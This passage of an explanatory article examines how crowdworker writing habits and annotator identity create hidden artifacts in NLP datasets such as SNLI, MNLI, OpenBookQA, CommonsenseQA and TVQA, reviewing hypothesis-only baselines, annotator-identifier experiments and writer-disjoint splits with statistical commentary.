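# Annotator identity and crowdworker writing style as hidden artifacts in language datasets

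## How do crowdworkers write language datasets, and what is an artifact?

A language dataset is a collection of texts with answers attached. Researchers train language models on one part and test them on the rest. Some datasets gather existing text. Many others consist of sentences that people were paid to write, usually through crowdsourcing, in which an online marketplace distributes the work in small pieces. People paid to produce this data are called annotators, and they include writers, who compose text, and labelers, who only judge text from elsewhere. Writers have habits of phrasing, and often a handful of them produce most of a dataset. When a writer's habits correlate with the right answers, a model can learn the habits instead of the task, and its test score then overstates what it can do. This problem is called annotator bias.

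### From prompt to finished item

Much of the evidence comes from natural language inference (NLI). A model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open, in which case the label is "neutral". Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, presented SNLI, a Stanford corpus of about 570,000 such pairs, which some 2,500 workers on the marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk helped to write. A worker saw the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and had to supply three new captions. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these model answers:

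- definitely true (entailment): "There are animals outdoors."
- possibly true (neutral): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- definitely false (contradiction): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Each sentence takes the label of the box the worker typed it into. This is cheap and keeps the three classes equal in size, but the worker knows the label before writing the sentence.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four other workers then chose a label afresh, and the majority of the five votes became the official label, which matched the writer's own in 91.2% of cases. In an early batch, the team caught some of these checkers guessing at random, deleted their work, and from then on used only about 30 trusted workers. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed nearly the same procedure for MultiNLI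 (often MNLI), hiring an organized group of 387 workers. MultiNLI has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres, including fiction, telephone calls and government reports.

Multiple-choice questions are harder to write. For OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Mihaylov, Clark and colleagues (2018, *Can a Suit of Armor Conduct Electricity?*) accepted only workers with the marketplace's "masters" qualification. Each worker saw one science fact, such as "metal is a thermal conductor", and had to think of a second, everyday fact to combine with it, such as "steel is made of metal". The worker then used both facts to write a question, one right answer and three wrong ones. In this example, the question was which of four things would let the most heat through. The right answer was a steel spoon in a cafeteria, and the wrong ones were a new pair of jeans, cotton candy and a cotton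 hat.

Software then checked that the four answers were of similar length and free of words like "not". Next, the worker tested the question on two simple programs, one that searched for matching text and one that relied on word associations, and had to rewrite it if either program answered correctly. Finally, five other workers tried the question, and it was kept only if at least four got it right. Of the 8,140 questions that reached this last step, 5,957 remained.

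For *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) gave each writer a word such as "river" and three related places (waterfall, bridge, valley), and asked for one question per place. They kept only writers who had at least 75% of their questions approved by a separate group of checkers.

### How few people write most of the data

This screening is sensible, since careless writers produce useless items, but it also leaves a small workforce. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, obtained the writers' identifiers for the last three datasets and counted the writers. The means and top-five shares below are calculated from their figures.

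| Dataset | Examples | Writers | Mean per writer | Top writer's share | Top five writers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 402,517 | 380 | 1,059 | 9.6% | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 5,457 | 84 | 65 | 24% | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11,096 | 132 | 84 | 17.1% | 70% |

The mean number of examples per writer doesn't show how unevenly the writing was divided. One person wrote nearly 39,000 of the MNLI hypotheses, and one person wrote almost a quarter of OpenBookQA. Talmor and colleagues report that ten people wrote more than 85% of the CommonsenseQA questions, though the total number of writers is a little uncertain because their own count is 122.

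### Training, and who ends up in the test set

A model usually meets such a dataset late in its training. In pretraining it works through a large body of ordinary text and learns to predict words in it. BERT, the Google model in many of the studies on this subject, learns to fill in words that the training program has hidden. Fine-tuning then continues the training on the labeled examples. Geva and colleagues, for instance, put one extra layer on top of BERT to turn its output into scores for the possible answers, and ran through the training examples three times. For a multiple-choice question, BERT reads the question together with each candidate answer in turn and gives candidate *i* a score *s<sub>i</sub>*. The scores become probabilities,

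*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*),

and training adjusts the model's weights so that the right candidate's probability rises. Any feature of the text that helps with this will do. Nothing in the procedure separates what a sentence means from a quirk in how somebody put it.

To find out what the model has learned, builders hold back part of the data as a test set, and usually another part, the development set, for adjusting the training. They commonly choose these parts at random. CommonsenseQA's main split, for example, puts 80% of the questions in the training set and 10% each in the development and test sets.

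A random split almost guarantees that some of the same people wrote both training and test examples. If a writer contributed *n* examples and a fraction *f* of the data goes to the test set, the chance that the test set contains none of that writer's examples is roughly (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a writer with 65 examples and a test set of one tenth, this is about one in a thousand. The most productive CommonsenseQA writer would have around 190 questions in a random tenth of the data, and some 1,700 in the rest for a model to learn from.

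Dataset builders worried about overlap in content between the parts of a dataset, rather than overlap in writers. SNLI and MultiNLI keep each premise within a single part, but the same writer can still appear in several. Talmor and colleagues also tried a split in which no question concept, such as "river", appeared in two parts. Their best model scored higher on it than on the random split (63.6% against 55.9%), so they made the harder random split the standard. OpenBookQA is a partial exception. Geva and colleagues report that its second most productive writer, who wrote 7.8% of the examples, does not appear in the original development set, which would almost never happen in a random split.

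### What a classifier can do without the premise

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that a model can often predict the label from the wording of the hypothesis alone. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a loose collection of words and word pairs, on SNLI hypotheses without the premises. Inference is impossible without a premise, so the classifier should have done about as well as always guessing the most common label, which is correct 34.3% of the time. Instead, it labeled 67.0% of the test set correctly. On MultiNLI, it reached 53.9% for genres in its training data and 52.3% for new ones, compared with about 35% for always guessing the most common label.

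The patterns behind this result are artifacts. An artifact is a pattern in a dataset that predicts the label because of how people made the data, not because of the task. The classifier is a partial-input model, meaning it gets only part of the input it should need. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently found the same thing in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*. Their network reached 69.0% on SNLI and did better than always guessing the most common label on six of the ten NLI datasets they tried. They also pointed out that such success doesn't always come from artifacts. In one of the ten datasets, the task is to decide whether the subject of a sentence was sentient, and a model can use world knowledge to answer yes for "experts" and no for "the campaign".

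Some of the clues are single words. The measure that Poliak and colleagues used for these "give-aways" is the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label:

*p*(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word).

This probability is about one third for a word that carries no information about the label. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025) computed it for a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs. "Nobody" indicates contradiction with probability 0.93 and "sleeping" with 0.84, since someone asleep is not doing what people in photographs are usually doing. "Vacation" (0.94) and "favorite" (0.88) indicate neutral hypotheses, which add detail that the caption leaves open. "Humans" (0.95) and "least", as in "at least" (0.92), indicate entailment, where the writer has made the caption vaguer.

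However, no single word explains much. "Nobody" occurs 592 times in the whole sample, in fewer than one in 200 hypotheses. On SNLI, a classifier that Proebsting and Poliak restricted to the ten most informative words barely did better than always guessing the most common label, while one with the full vocabulary got 64%. The signal comes from many weak clues, including the length of the hypothesis. Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the neutral hypotheses have nine or more words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer.

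Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that see both sentences also rely on these clues. They divided the SNLI test set into items that their premise-blind classifier got right and items that it got wrong. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is large, but the items that the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons. And a model that used only the clues would have scored far below 72.7% on items where the clues point to the wrong label.

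Multiple-choice data have the same weakness. After all their filtering, Mihaylov and colleagues found that a network shown only the four answers to an OpenBookQA item, without the question, still picked the right one 49.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

The problem persists, though testing for it has become common. *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) describes artifacts as routine in language benchmarks and cites fact-checking data on which a model that reads only the claim performs about as well as models that also read the evidence. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces an NLI dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, includes a hypothesis-only test in which two 27-billion-parameter models scored between 21% and 29%, below the one third expected from guessing. That is reassuring, although the strictest version of the test trains the model on hypotheses from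 the same dataset, so it can learn any patterns peculiar to them.

### Shared habits, personal habits and disagreement

A hypothesis-only score combines the habits that all writers share with the habits of individual writers. If a word *w* predicts a label because of a shared habit, *p*(label | *w*) is high whoever the writer is. If the habit is personal, the probability is high within one writer's examples and near one third in everyone else's. Using "sleeping" is probably a shared habit, because it is such an obvious way to contradict a caption. A personal habit would be a worker answering every request for a false caption with the same stock sentence, which would predict the label perfectly in that worker's examples but would not help predict it in anyone else's. Bowman and colleagues saw a few workers reuse sentences like this and added a warning to their instructions.

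Counts over a whole dataset often cannot show whether a pattern comes from most of the writers or only a few. In OpenBookQA, the right answer came first in 69% of the questions before Mihaylov and colleagues shuffled the options. Most writers may have written down the right answer before inventing the wrong ones, or the pattern may come from the five people who wrote over half of the questions. If those five always put the right answer first, the others could have done so hardly more often than chance.

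Testing a model on new writers can expose its reliance on earlier writers' personal habits, because those habits stop helping the model or mislead it. The test will not expose reliance on habits that the new writers share, since these still help the model.

Disagreement among labelers is a separate issue because it concerns the answer, not the wording. People can disagree about a sentence whose wording doesn't hint at the label, and they can all agree on one that contains a telling word such as "nobody". Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels for each of some 1,500 SNLI pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis says the person is falling to safety. Fifty people labeled this entailment and fifty labeled it neutral. Such an even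 split is not typical, since Nie and colleagues deliberately chose pairs on which the original five votes had split three to two or worse. But milder disagreement is common. When Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, had five people relabel 225 SNLI pairs that were originally neutral, the five were unanimous on only 105.

The hypothesis-only result shows that the wording of these datasets reveals labels, but not whose wording does so. When each example is linked to its writer, researchers can test, as Geva and colleagues did in 2019, whether a model does better when it knows who wrote an example, whether it can identify the writer from the text, and whether it does worse on people whose writing it has never seen. If it does worse, they can ask whether those people's style is the cause or whether some people simply write harder questions.

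## Does a model do better when it knows who wrote an example?

In the first of their 2019 experiments, Geva and colleagues told the model who had written each example. They fine-tuned BERT-base, the smaller of the original BERT models, with and without this information. Without it, an example was the usual words *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, … and a label *y*. With it, a unique identifier *z* for the writer came first:

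((*w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …), *y*) → ((*z*, *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub>, …), *y*)

The team gave the model the identifier in training and when measuring its accuracy on the development set. The ID gain is the rise in accuracy.

| Dataset | Without identifier | With identifier | ID gain | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 4.2 points | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 1.7 points | 0.12 |
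| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | 1.6 points | 0.0000005 |

The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the identifier made no difference. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the CommonsenseQA gain is not significant. Geva and colleagues wrote that the identifier improves performance on all three datasets. The raw scores did improve on all three, but their test does not support the claim for CommonsenseQA.

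The MNLI gain is no larger than the CommonsenseQA gain, but it is far more certain because the MNLI development set has about 10,000 pairs. The OpenBookQA set has 500 questions, so its 4.2-point gain amounts to 21 questions. For MNLI, the team used McNemar's test, which considers only the items that exactly one of the two models gets right. If *b* is the number that only the model with identifiers gets right, and *c* is the number that only the model without them gets right, the test statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). A gain of 1.6 points makes *b* − *c* about 160, and the reported *p*-value then implies that *b* + *c* is about 1,000. So the model with identifiers had roughly 580 new right answers and 420 new mistakes.

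Much of that turnover probably has nothing to do with writers. Two BERT models that differ only in the random numbers used in training will disagree on many items, and a *p*-value computed from one pair of trained models doesn't account for this variation. Geva and colleagues report one accuracy per condition, with no spread over repeated runs. In a later experiment on the two small question-answering datasets, they repeated some of the training nine times because the results varied so much. The OpenBookQA gain could therefore shrink or grow on a rerun.

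They also report no control with shuffled identifiers, which would have been easy to run. In such a control, each example would carry an identifier taken at random from another example, and the gain should vanish. If it didn't, the extra text at the front would be affecting training for reasons unrelated to the writer. A meaningless string seems unlikely to add 1.6 points on MNLI, so that gain is probably real.

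Later work on sentiment analysis found that the choice of string affects accuracy. In *UserIdentifier*, Mireshghallah, Shrivastava and colleagues (2021) put a fixed string for each user in front of that user's texts, much as Geva and colleagues had done. On film reviews with ten possible ratings, their model scored 45.1% without identifiers, 50.1% when the users were numbered, and 52.5% when each user had ten tokens (words or pieces of words) picked at random from the model's vocabulary. The last two kinds of identifier carried the same information about the user. The team attributes the difference to random strings overlapping less, which makes users easier to tell apart. With 200 random digits per user, accuracy fell to 33.3% because the digits left less room for the review. Geva and colleagues describe their identifiers only as textual and unique, so a different format might have produced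 larger gains.

### How the writer's identity can predict the answer

A writer's name can help a model predict an example's label, even though the name has no bearing on whether the premise entails the hypothesis. Writers may differ in how often they produce each label or in how they word the examples for each label.

Differences in label frequency between users can be extreme in text gathered from the internet. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) describes a set of tweets in which a single user wrote 1,927 of the 1,942 tagged as racist. A model given the user's identity can find nearly all of the racist tweets without using their text. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a milder effect in tweets labeled positive or negative. Their random identifiers added 2.4 points on a general sample of users and 4.1 points on a sample of users whose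 tweets were at least 80% positive or at least 80% negative.

Label frequency can't explain the gains that Geva and colleagues found. Williams and colleagues asked MNLI writers for one hypothesis per label for every premise, so each writer's examples are evenly divided among the three labels, and the writer's identifier alone doesn't help predict the label. Later checking disturbed this balance slightly, because the majority vote overruled the writer's label for 5.6% of the checked pairs. But the checkers saw only development and test examples, so a model could not learn from the training set which writers they tended to overrule.

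For the multiple-choice datasets, the reason is in the arithmetic of the model. The same identifier accompanies every candidate answer that BERT scores. Suppose that the identifier by itself raises a candidate's score by some amount *c*. It then raises every candidate's score by *c*, and the probabilities stay as they were:

exp(*s<sub>i</sub>* + *c*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>* + *c*) = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*)

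The identifier can change the model's choice only in combination with the wording of the question or the candidates. The model also can't use an annotator's habit such as typing the right answer first, because its input doesn't include the order of the options.

That leaves differences in wording between writers. One MNLI writer might contradict a premise by inserting "not", while another changes a detail such as a place or a number. One OpenBookQA writer might make the right answer more specific than the wrong ones, and another might do the opposite. A model given the writer's identity could apply that writer's pattern. Writers had less room for such habits in CommonsenseQA, because Talmor and colleagues took the right answer and three of the four wrong ones from ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts. The writer composed only the question and one wrong answer, whereas OpenBookQA's writers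 composed all of their options. This may be why the gain was larger on OpenBookQA, although with development sets this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

Differences in wording can produce an ID gain on their own. Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2023) showed this in *PerPLM* with restaurant reviews from 500 people and film and television reviews from 400. They discarded reviews until each reviewer had equal numbers of positive, neutral and negative ones, so that label frequency no longer differed between reviewers. Adding a random identifier for each reviewer still raised F1 (explained below) by 1.2 to 1.7 points for three models on the restaurant reviews and one on the film and television reviews. These gains are averages over five training runs that varied by only a few tenths of a point, so they are more reliable than the 2019 results, which came from single runs. Replacing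 the random identifier with a sample of the reviewer's other writing did no better, which suggests that the model only needed to tell the reviewers apart and learned their habits from the training examples.

The reviewers chose their own star ratings, so an identifier can reveal how strictly a person grades as well as how they write. "It was fine" may go with three stars from one reviewer and four from another. MNLI's writers had less freedom because they had to write one sentence of each kind, but they could still differ in what they counted as merely possible or as false.

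Video question answering gives a more direct view of personal wording. TVQA is a set of questions about clips from television shows, each with five answer options. In *What Gives the Answer Away?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained a separate model for each of its ten most productive writers, using 1,980 of that person's questions. The model was RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, and it never saw the clips. On 220 further questions by the same person, the models scored 64.5% for one writer, 31.4% for another and 24.6% for a third, compared with 20% for guessing. The right answers were therefore much easier to spot from the text for some writers than for others.

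When Yang and colleagues tested each model on the other nine writers' questions, accuracy mostly fell. Cues to the right answer in one person's questions often didn't carry over to another's. The exception was a writer whose own model scored 90.0% and whose questions the other nine models also answered well, presumably because that person's habits were common. Subject matter may explain some of these results, because a model trained on a writer who mostly covered one show could learn facts about its characters.

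### Can a model tell who wrote an example?

A model that isn't given the identifier may still be able to work out the writer from the text. To test this, Geva and colleagues replaced each example's label with the name of its writer and fine-tuned BERT-base to predict it. The possible labels were the five most productive writers in the dataset and "other" for everyone else.

They reported an F1 score for each of the top writers. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the examples attributed to a writer that the writer really wrote. Recall is the share of the writer's examples that the classifier finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

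F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose someone wrote 100 examples and the classifier attributes 120 to that person, 88 of them correctly. Precision is then 0.73, recall is 0.88 and F1 is 0.80. Accuracy would be misleading here because the top five writers produced only 22% of MNLI. A classifier that always answered "other" would be right about 78% of the time, but its F1 for each of the five would be zero.

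On CommonsenseQA, the five scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The top OpenBookQA writer, who wrote 24% of the examples, had a score of about 0.8. On MNLI, all five scores were below 0.5, and Geva and colleagues concluded that the model was poor at recognizing MNLI's writers.

That judgment is a little harsh, because the F1 score from guessing depends on how much of the data a writer produced. If a writer produced a fraction *q* of the data, a classifier that names this writer at random for a fraction *q* of the examples gets an F1 of about *q*, and one that names the writer every time gets 2*q* / (1 + *q*). For the most productive MNLI writer, with 9.6% of the data, these scores are 0.10 and 0.18. For the fifth most productive, with 2.4%, both are below 0.05. A score of 0.4 would be far above guessing for either of them, but for the top OpenBookQA writer, naming the writer every time would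 already give 0.39.

Geva and colleagues also found that the classifier recognized people better the more they had written. This must be partly because it had more of their examples to learn from and because a common answer is easier to get right than a rare one. The experiment doesn't show how well a model can recognize the dozens or hundreds of people who wrote little, since they were all grouped together.

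### Style, topic or repeated material?

High recognition scores don't prove that the classifier identified writers by their style. It received the whole example, including material from the dataset's builders, and some of that material is linked to particular writers.

This problem is severe in CommonsenseQA. Workers wrote questions in sets of three about a single concept, such as "river", and had to mention the concept in every question. The random split scattered these sets. If all three questions passed the checks, a development question would have at least one companion in the training set with probability 1 − 0.2² = 96%. Only 12,247 of the 16,242 questions made it into the dataset, which lowers the probability to about 84%. The dataset has 2,254 question concepts, or about five questions for each, so often only one or two people wrote the questions about a concept. A classifier could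 therefore identify the writer from the concept without using style.

A simple check would be to train the classifier on the split that Talmor and colleagues made by concept, to see how well it still recognizes annotators when it can't match concepts. Geva and colleagues report no such test, and until someone runs it, the scores of 0.76 to 0.91 are weak evidence about style.

MNLI doesn't have this leak, because no premise appears in more than one part of the data. The low MNLI scores may be partly due to this split and to the larger number of writers. A writer who worked mostly on telephone transcripts could still be recognizable from the genre of the premises.

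OpenBookQA provides the best evidence of the three for personal habits. Mihaylov and colleagues showed workers science facts drawn at random from a pool of 1,326. The top writer wrote about 1,300 questions, and other people wrote questions from the same pool, so the fact behind a question is almost no help in identifying its writer. The score of 0.8 must come mainly from what the writer added, which includes choices of subject as well as phrasing, because the workers thought up the everyday situations themselves. Someone who keeps setting questions in cafeterias is as recognizable as someone with a favorite phrase, and a model can exploit either habit, though only the second is style in the usual sense.

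Researchers who identify authors, in forensic work for example, have run into the same difficulty. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, designed an experiment to separate topic from style, using newspaper articles from the *Guardian*. They trained classifiers on one group of journalists writing about one topic and another group writing about a second topic, then swapped the topics for the test. A classifier that relies on topic will tend to name somebody from the wrong group, while one that ignores topic but can't distinguish the styles will confuse people within a group. BERT and RoBERTa did poorly, and were beaten by simple counts of words and short word sequences. The comparison wasn't entirely fair to BERT, since Altakrori and colleagues left its weights frozen and trained only a final layer, whereas Geva and colleagues adjusted the whole model. Still, the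 result is a reason not to assume that BERT recognizes people by their style. Whether style and content can be separated at all remains an open question, according to *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025).

Identifying writers by style is hard even for much larger models. Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues (2026), in *When Writing Style Drifts*, fine-tuned a 31-billion-parameter language model to decide whether the same person had written two German texts. To limit clues from topic, they took same-author pairs from different forum threads or, for stories, from different works. They discarded texts under 50 words as too short to show a style, whereas CommonsenseQA questions average 13 words. In tests across genres, the model reached F1 scores of up to 0.77, compared with 0.67 for answering "same person" every time. The tasks differ a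 great deal, since Kiefer and colleagues tested on people absent from the training data, while Geva and colleagues trained BERT to pick out five people using hundreds or thousands of examples from each. Even so, BERT's scores of up to 0.91 on such short texts make it more likely that repeated concepts were helping.

### A clue that works only if the writer is known

An example with invented numbers shows how the ID gain and recognition are connected. Suppose that two people, A and B, each write 100 contradictions and 100 entailments. A uses the word "never" in 80% of contradictions and 20% of entailments, and B does the reverse. The counts are as follows.

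| Writer | Contradictions with "never" | Entailments with "never" | Contradictions as a share of all uses of "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| B | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A model given only whether "never" is present does no better than chance. Neither does a model given only the writer's name, because each writer's labels are balanced. A model given both gets 80% right by predicting "contradiction" when A uses the word or B leaves it out, and "entailment" otherwise.

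Now take the identifier away, but let the model recognize the writer from other features of the text, such as punctuation, with 90% accuracy. When it has the right person, it answers correctly 80% of the time. When it has the wrong person, it applies the rule backwards and answers correctly only 20% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74.

So the model would score 74% on a test where it should score 50%, and it would never have looked at a premise.

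Tests of single words would not reveal this. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, proposed one of the more careful tests of this type. They argue that in a real test of language understanding, no single word should predict the label. For a word that occurs *n* times, they compare the observed share *p̂* of a label with the share *p*<sub>0</sub> expected by chance:

*z* = (*p̂* − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / √(*p*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>0</sub>) / *n*)

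A large *z* marks the word as an artifact. In the example, both *p̂* and *p*<sub>0</sub> are 0.5, so *z* is zero regardless of the dataset's size.

The effects cancel exactly only because A and B write equal amounts. If A wrote 60% of the data, contradictions would make up 56% of the sentences with "never", and the test could detect that with enough data. But Gardner and colleagues set a strict threshold for SNLI because they were testing 28,000 different words at once, and "never" would have to occur about 1,700 times to reach it. Even then, the 56% would badly understate how useful the word is, since it predicts the label correctly 80% of the time once the writer is known.

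The example also raises a problem for the theory behind the test. Gardner and colleagues argue that information about the label should come from how features interact, because words form meaning in combination. But the link between "never" and the writer is also an interaction, and it has nothing to do with meaning. They acknowledge that word counts are a somewhat arbitrary choice of simple feature, and that dataset builders may want to control for more complex ones.

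### Why good recognition can shrink the ID gain

In the invented example, a model that can't recognize writers goes from 50% to 80% accuracy when it receives the identifier, an ID gain of 30 points. A model that recognizes writers 90% of the time goes from 74% to 80%, a gain of 6 points, yet only this model's ordinary test score is inflated. In general, if the model recognizes the writer with probability *r* and acts on its guess, its accuracy without the identifier is 0.2 + 0.6*r*, and the ID gain is 0.6 × (1 − *r*).

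| Recognition accuracy | Accuracy without identifier | Accuracy with identifier | ID gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 75% | 65% | 80% | 15 points |
| 90% | 74% | 80% | 6 points |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The ID gain therefore measures only the information about the writer that the model has not already recovered from the text. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, worked out the general theory for a different purpose, which was to measure what one layer of a language model contributes beyond another. In their notation, adapted to this case with text *X*, identifier *Z* and label *Y*, the contribution of the identifier is

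*I*<sub>V</sub>(*Z* → *Y* | *X*) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(*Y* | *X*, *Z*).

Here *H*<sub>V</sub> is the lowest average uncertainty about the label that any model in a family V can achieve with the given inputs. If the text fully reveals the writer and V contains every possible function, the identifier adds nothing, even if the writer's habits strongly predict the label. But the identifier may add a lot when V contains only models that can't identify the writer from the text. Geva and colleagues measured accuracy instead of uncertainty, so the formula doesn't describe their numbers exactly, but the same reasoning applies.

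A small ID gain, then, can mean that writers' habits hardly predict the label, that the model already recognizes the writers and uses their habits, or that the model made poor use of the identifier, as with the numbered users in the sentiment experiments. How far to trust the test score depends heavily on which explanation is right. Likewise, a smaller ID gain in a newer model than in an older one would not show that the newer model relies less on writers' habits.

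The 2019 results don't show which explanation is right. On CommonsenseQA, the classifier recognized writers well and the gain was small and uncertain, as one would expect if the model were already identifying writers. On MNLI, recognition was lower and the gain was small but almost certainly real. But OpenBookQA had the largest gain even though the classifier recognized its top writer well. Three datasets that differ in size, format and number of writers are too few to show a trend.

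The recognition scores come from a classifier that Geva and colleagues trained to identify writers, so they show that the text contains clues to the writer that BERT can learn when trained to do so. A model trained only to answer the questions might never pick up those clues, or might pick them up without benefiting from them. The scores therefore don't establish Geva and colleagues' conclusion that the model captures information about the annotators. Measuring whether a model relies on the writers' habits requires a test in which those habits stop being useful, such as one on questions by people who wrote none of the training data.

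## Do models do worse on writers they have not seen?

A writer-disjoint split divides a dataset so that no writer contributes to both the training set and the test set. Geva and colleagues made ten such splits for each of their three datasets. For each split, they held out one or more writers, trained BERT-base on the other writers' examples, and tested it on the held-out writers' examples.

The resulting accuracy is hard to interpret by itself, because holding out a productive writer also shrinks the training set. Without its top writer, OpenBookQA loses almost a quarter of its questions. Geva and colleagues therefore paired each split with a random split of the same size and reported the difference:

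difference = accuracy on the writer-disjoint split − accuracy on the random split

A negative difference means that the model did worse on the unseen writers. The team held out one of the five most productive writers in half of the splits, and a group of five people who had written much less in the other half. They ran each experiment three times, or nine times for the small groups in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. The table gives the mean differences in percentage points, and the averages are calculated from them.

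| Dataset | Five groups of minor writers | Average | Five most productive writers, one at a time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | −14.7, −19.4, −12.4, −13.7, −23.3 | −16.7 | −0.9, −13.5, −5.8, +8.2, +3.1 | −1.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | −9.5, +6.5, −6.1, +1.6, +1.8 | −1.1 | +4.2, +7.7, −2.8, −3.8, +1.6 | +1.4 |
| MNLI | +2.5, −1.1, −4.6, −1.5, +0.5 | −0.8 | −2.5, −3.0, +2.9, +0.8, +4.6 | +0.6 |

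On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell by 12 to 23 points for all five groups of minor writers. The same model scored 52.2% on the original development set, so a 23-point drop from there would leave it at about 29%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In the rest of the table, 12 of the 25 differences were negative, about as many as chance would produce. Geva and colleagues concluded that models often fail to generalize to new annotators, but most of the support for this comes from the minor writers in OpenBookQA.

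BERT recognized the top OpenBookQA writer's questions well when trained to do so, but it answered them almost as well when it had seen none of that writer's questions in training. There was therefore no sign that it relied on recognizing the writer, unless the questions were also easier than average and this hid a drop in performance.

The model scored 4.2 and 7.7 points higher on questions by the two most productive CommonsenseQA writers when it had never seen their work. These writers may have written easy questions, but the dataset's structure could also explain the result. Each concept has a set of three questions that share the same related words among their options, and each word is the right answer once. In a random split, a model can learn from one question that "waterfall" goes with "river" and then wrongly choose "waterfall" for another question in the set. Holding out a writer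 prevents this error by keeping the three questions together. Splitting by concept does the same, and it also raised accuracy for Talmor and colleagues.

### How much of this is chance?

The smallest held-out groups in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA wrote only about 44 questions between them. If a model's true accuracy is *p*, its score on *n* questions has a standard error of

√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*),

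which is 7.5 points for *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 44. Training the model nine times doesn't reduce this error, because the 44 questions stay the same. The random split has an error of its own, which brings the total to between 8 and 11 points, depending on whether the team drew a new random split for each run.

By this standard, none of the five CommonsenseQA results for minor writers is distinguishable from zero. Their average could reflect a true fall of 7 points or a true rise of 5. The OpenBookQA results are much stronger. All five are falls, and their average is at least four times its standard error, assuming no writer belongs to two groups. Some of them would be doubtful alone, such as the fall of 12.4 points on about 65 questions, which is less than twice its standard error.

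Each MNLI group contributed at least 6,000 pairs, so the standard error is well below one point. The 4.6-point fall and the 2.5-point rise are therefore real differences between groups of people, but they don't show a consistent disadvantage for unseen writers.

"Minor" also means something different in MNLI than in OpenBookQA. People in the MNLI minor groups each wrote at least 1,200 pairs, more than the dataset average, while those in the OpenBookQA groups each wrote 9 to 26 questions. MNLI has no result for people who wrote only a few examples.

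The OpenBookQA drop is probably real, but its cause is less clear. The five most productive writers wrote 53% of that dataset, so about half of any random test set is their work, and the model has trained on hundreds of their other questions. The model trains on very little work by someone who wrote nine questions, even in a random split, since at most eight of them could be in the training set. The experiment therefore compares writers who are unfamiliar to the model with those who wrote most of the dataset. This comparison is needed to tell whether a benchmark score would hold for new writers, but it doesn't establish that familiarity makes the difference, because occasional writers may also have had less practice and written more confusing questions. Geva and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by moving some of a held-out writer's examples into the training set, but they did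 this only for the productive writers.

Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) say in *Cascading Biases* that they replicated the drop on new reading-comprehension questions, but the accuracies they report average about 87.5% on both random writer-disjoint splits and ordinary random splits.

### Answering questions about a video without the video

Yang and colleagues ran the other main experiment with unseen writers, using the TVQA dataset. Lei, Yu and colleagues built this dataset from 21,793 clips of six television shows, including *Friends* and *House* (*TVQA*, 2018). They paid workers $1.30 per clip to watch 60 or 90 seconds of video with subtitles and write seven questions, each with one right answer and four wrong ones. The questions had to point to a moment in the clip, as in "What was House saying before he leaned over the bed?"

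Yang and colleagues tested RoBERTa without the clips and subtitles and compared its results with those of earlier models. Random guessing would score 20%. Lei and colleagues tested people who had not written the questions. The two teams used different held-out parts of TVQA, so small gaps between people and models mean little.

| Who or what answered | Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, with its own weights frozen | Question and options | 30.8% |
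| People | Question and options | 32.6% |
| GloVe and LSTM | Question and options | 42.8% |
| RoBERTa | Options only | 46.6% |
| BERT | Question and options | 46.9% |
| RoBERTa | Question and options | 48.9% |
| BERT | Question, options, video and subtitles | 72.4% |
| People | Question, options, video and subtitles | 89.4% |

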